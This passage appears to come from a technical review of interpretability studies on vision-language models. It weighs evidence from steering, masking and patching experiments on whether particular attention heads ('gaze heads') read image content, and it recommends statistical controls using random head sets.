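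Kadir and Sonntag's pilot study with weaker steering fits this explanation. At a bias of 3, the two sets chosen with named objects and question tokens scored 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. The comics version of the gaze-head selection also beat all its random sets, though the COCO version did not. At higher strengths, the scores of the three successful sets fell and the random results spread out. This suggests that the selected heads may have a specific ability to steer, which the usual strength obscures. But the pilot used only five random sets per selection, so a set no better than random would have a one-in-six chance of beating them all.

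Gandikota and Bau found a different pattern when they compared bias strengths on comic strips. With gaze heads, accuracy was 33.2% at a bias of 1 and between 76.8% and 83.1% at biases from 10 to 10,000, while with random heads it never exceeded 15.2%. Gandikota and Bau asked for descriptions, whereas Kadir and Sonntag asked for letters in a grid, so Kadir and Sonntag's results don't overturn the finding that gaze heads can redirect a description of a comic strip. Their results do show that steering better than one random set of heads on one task is weak evidence that the selected heads are special.

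The outcome also varied across tasks and models. On 11 other pointing tasks, 20 gaze heads had an average steering score of 0.139, and a random set of heads scored 0.102, which is 73% as high. On eight other models, random sets scored about zero or below, while gaze heads scored above zero on seven of the eight.

### Masking separates the selections

Masking gave a much clearer result. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 random sets for each of the two selections with named objects and question tokens. The selected sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, higher than every random set, while the random sets averaged 0.002 and −0.001. The differences were 17 to 19 times the standard deviation of the random scores. Only these two of the 12 selections remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, partly because the researchers drew only 20 random sets for the others. No selection based on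 the last token scored above all of its random sets.

High attention to the image was not enough to make a set of heads necessary. The 100 heads that attended most to the image were dispensable as a group, with a masking score of −0.002. Each set chosen from question tokens also contained 38 to 48 of these heads, so many of them may still be among those necessary for the model's answers.

When a photograph shows none of the options, the correct letter is already near the 25% expected from guessing, so subtracting the drop in that condition can't remove the effect of general damage from the score. To investigate this weakness, the researchers masked image attention in sets of heads chosen to disrupt the model, such as all the heads in three neighbouring layers or 400 random heads. These sets scored at most 0.025.

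In another version, they hid only one photograph in a grid from the selected heads. Hiding the photograph with the answer reduced the probability of the correct letter by 0.381 and 0.333 more than hiding another photograph did. Replacing the photograph with grey had an effect of 0.716, the largest possible in this test. For four sets of heads chosen from the last token, the effect was at most 0.007. This is the study's best evidence for selective use, because hiding either photograph blocks the same heads from an equally large part of the image.

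These heads are necessary only in a limited sense. In a repeat of the single-photograph test, masking either of the two strongest sets lowered the probability of the correct letter from 99.5% to about 88%. The model usually answered correctly without these 100 heads, which fits the redundancy that Kim and colleagues measured in other VLMs.

Masking only the top 20 heads gave scores of 0.036 and 0.015. Park and colleagues found a far larger effect from 20 heads, but a model probably has fewer alternative ways to draw an accurate box than to choose one of four object names. The task may also explain why the most important heads were those chosen using reply tokens in their study and question tokens here. A model writes many tokens to give a box, and heads can read the image at each one. In the multiple-choice test, the first reply token is the answer, so heads that read the image mainly while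 the model writes can do little to help. This can't be the whole explanation, because the heads chosen using reply tokens did matter in the grid test, with scores of 0.181 to 0.268.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Qwen3-VL-8B. Masking heads selected with named objects and question tokens also had an effect in Qwen3-VL-4B (0.054) and Qwen2-VL-7B (0.029), but in Qwen2-VL-7B, heads selected from the last token were also weakly necessary (0.024). Tests on five other models used only one random set per selection. Kadir and Sonntag acknowledge that they only blocked attention, and suggest repeating the tests with mean ablation and activation patching.

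### Selecting gaze heads by patching

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead selected heads by their effect on the answer. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?". They paired each run with one on a different picture and question, and copied one kind of information at a time between the two. They designed the pairs so that copying a location, a requested shape or a finished answer would each lead to a different letter.

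They patched all 1,152 heads one at a time on 200 pairs, used 100 more pairs to decide how many heads to keep and reported results on another 500. The selected heads fall into groups with different jobs:

- 16 "binding heads" act at the word "star" and work out which panel has the star.
- 16 "relay heads" carry that location to the last prompt token.
- 32 "gaze heads" use the location at the last token to read the letter from the panel.

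Copying the gaze heads' queries from the paired run made the model read the panel requested in that run in 74.0% of cases. Copying queries for the same number of random heads from the same layers did so in 0.0%. When the gaze heads kept their own queries but were given value vectors from the other picture, the model gave that picture's letter in 93.7% of cases. This is evidence that the heads carry the panel's content as well as attending to it.

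The researchers compared these 32 heads with the 100 that Gandikota and Bau had selected by attention. Twenty-three of the 32 were also among the 100. But copying the queries of all 100 redirected only 64.2% of answers, and copying the image values they read changed 50.0%. Attention was therefore a useful first guide, but patching found a smaller and more effective set. Patching's advantage may come partly from the task, because the 32 heads were selected on these letter questions and the 100 on comic strips.

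The new gaze heads are also specialised. When the panels contained three-letter words and the model had to write the word, copying image values through these heads transferred the word in only 1.4% of cases and its first letter in another 15.8%. A search using drawn objects found a partly different set of heads.

Blocking the gaze heads from attending to the image left 88.2% of answers correct. Also blocking the tokens between "star" and the last token from attending to the image left only 2.6% correct. When only the word "star" and the gaze heads at the last token could attend to the image, the model answered correctly in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when random heads replaced the gaze heads. The gaze heads can therefore supply the answer, but the model can usually get it another way.

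The planning study doesn't cite Kadir and Sonntag, and it addresses only part of their criticism. It selects heads by effect, tests them on separate examples and compares them with random heads from the same layers. Its patches also insert vectors from real runs, which avoids the extreme attention patterns of strong steering. But it describes only one random set for each patch, so it doesn't measure how much random sets vary. The selected heads scored 74.0% and the random ones 0.0%, so luck is an unlikely explanation unless random sets vary as widely under patching as they did under steering. The study also doesn't repeat the original comic-strip steering with many random sets, so it adds new evidence for gaze heads but doesn't settle how strong the earlier evidence was.

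### Do question tokens receive the visual information?

Kadir and Sonntag masked the heads in their strongest COCO selection at only some positions. Masking them at the text tokens between the image and the last prompt token gave a score of 0.140, slightly above the 0.126 for masking them everywhere. Masking them only at the last token gave 0.000. They conclude that the effect comes from the question. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, Kim and colleagues found that image information entered the text at the marker "Assistant:", whose colon is the last token, and hardly at all at the question words.

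The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kadir and Sonntag's question and option tokens also include the markers that end the user's turn and start the model's, among them a counterpart to LLaVA's "Assistant". Some of the 0.140 could therefore come from the same kind of token that Kim and colleagues identified. Kadir and Sonntag did not mask the question words, options and markers separately, so we don't know how much.

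The planning study makes it plausible that markers play a part in Qwen3-VL-8B. When the gaze heads could not see the image, the tokens between "star" and the last token could supply the letter. Those tokens were a question mark, several such markers and the word "Answer". The study also shows that visual information reaches a question word, since the binding heads match "star" to the image at that word. In that task, the question word mainly receives a location, and later tokens receive the letter.

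The score of 0.000 at the last token doesn't show that it never reads the image. Kadir and Sonntag blocked the selected heads there, but the earlier tokens could still supply the same information, as they did in the planning study.

The studies also measure different things. Kim and colleagues' test identifies a route that is sufficient to produce the answer. Kadir and Sonntag left all other heads intact and measured what was lost, which identifies a route that the other heads can't fully replace. They had also chosen this set of heads by its attention from question tokens, which favours heads that act at those token positions.

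The task probably matters too. Kim and colleagues asked for the main object without naming any candidates, so no word in the question referred to anything specific in the picture. Kadir and Sonntag's prompt listed four objects, so heads could compare each name with the image as the model processed that name. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found a route through the question in LLaVA, and half of the question types that showed it also contained the possible answers. A difference between model families is less likely to be the full explanation, since Kim and colleagues also tested Qwen2-VL models.

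A direct test would use both questions in both models and block attention to the image from the question words, the options, the markers and the last token, first separately and then together. The combined test matters because if two routes can replace each other, both may look unnecessary when blocked one at a time.

### Controls for a claim that heads are used

A researcher who selects heads by attention needs enough random sets of heads for comparison to show how unusual the result is. If the selected set beats all $R$ random sets, the p-value is $1/(R+1)$, the smallest possible. This is 0.5 for one random set, 0.048 for 20 and 0.004 for 250. Testing 12 selections at once, as Kadir and Sonntag did, requires at least 239 random sets for a result to pass a standard correction for multiple tests.

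The random sets should have the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set and, where possible, similar attention to the image. Kadir and Sonntag's selected sets gave the image three to six times as much attention as the layer-matched random sets, so they repeated the comparison with random heads whose image attention was closer to that of the selected heads. The masking effects remained. They also recommend testing sets of different sizes, because an effect may appear at only one size.

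The test questions also need checking, because the model may be able to answer them without the image. On one grid task made from mathematical diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 85.0% of 40 questions correctly with a blank grey image and 82.5% with the real one. Questions like these can't show that a head is necessary for reading the image. Using separate examples to select the heads, choose how many to use and test them, as in the planning study, prevents the selection from inflating the result.

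The intervention also has to match the claim. Blocking the heads from attending to any of the image shows at most that the model's answer depends on something they read from it. To test whether the heads use information from the dog, one can hide only the dog's tokens from them and compare the effect with hiding an equally large area elsewhere in the image. To test whether they use the dog's colour, one can then replace the values they read from its tokens with values from a copy of the image in which the dog is recoloured, as in the test for head C.
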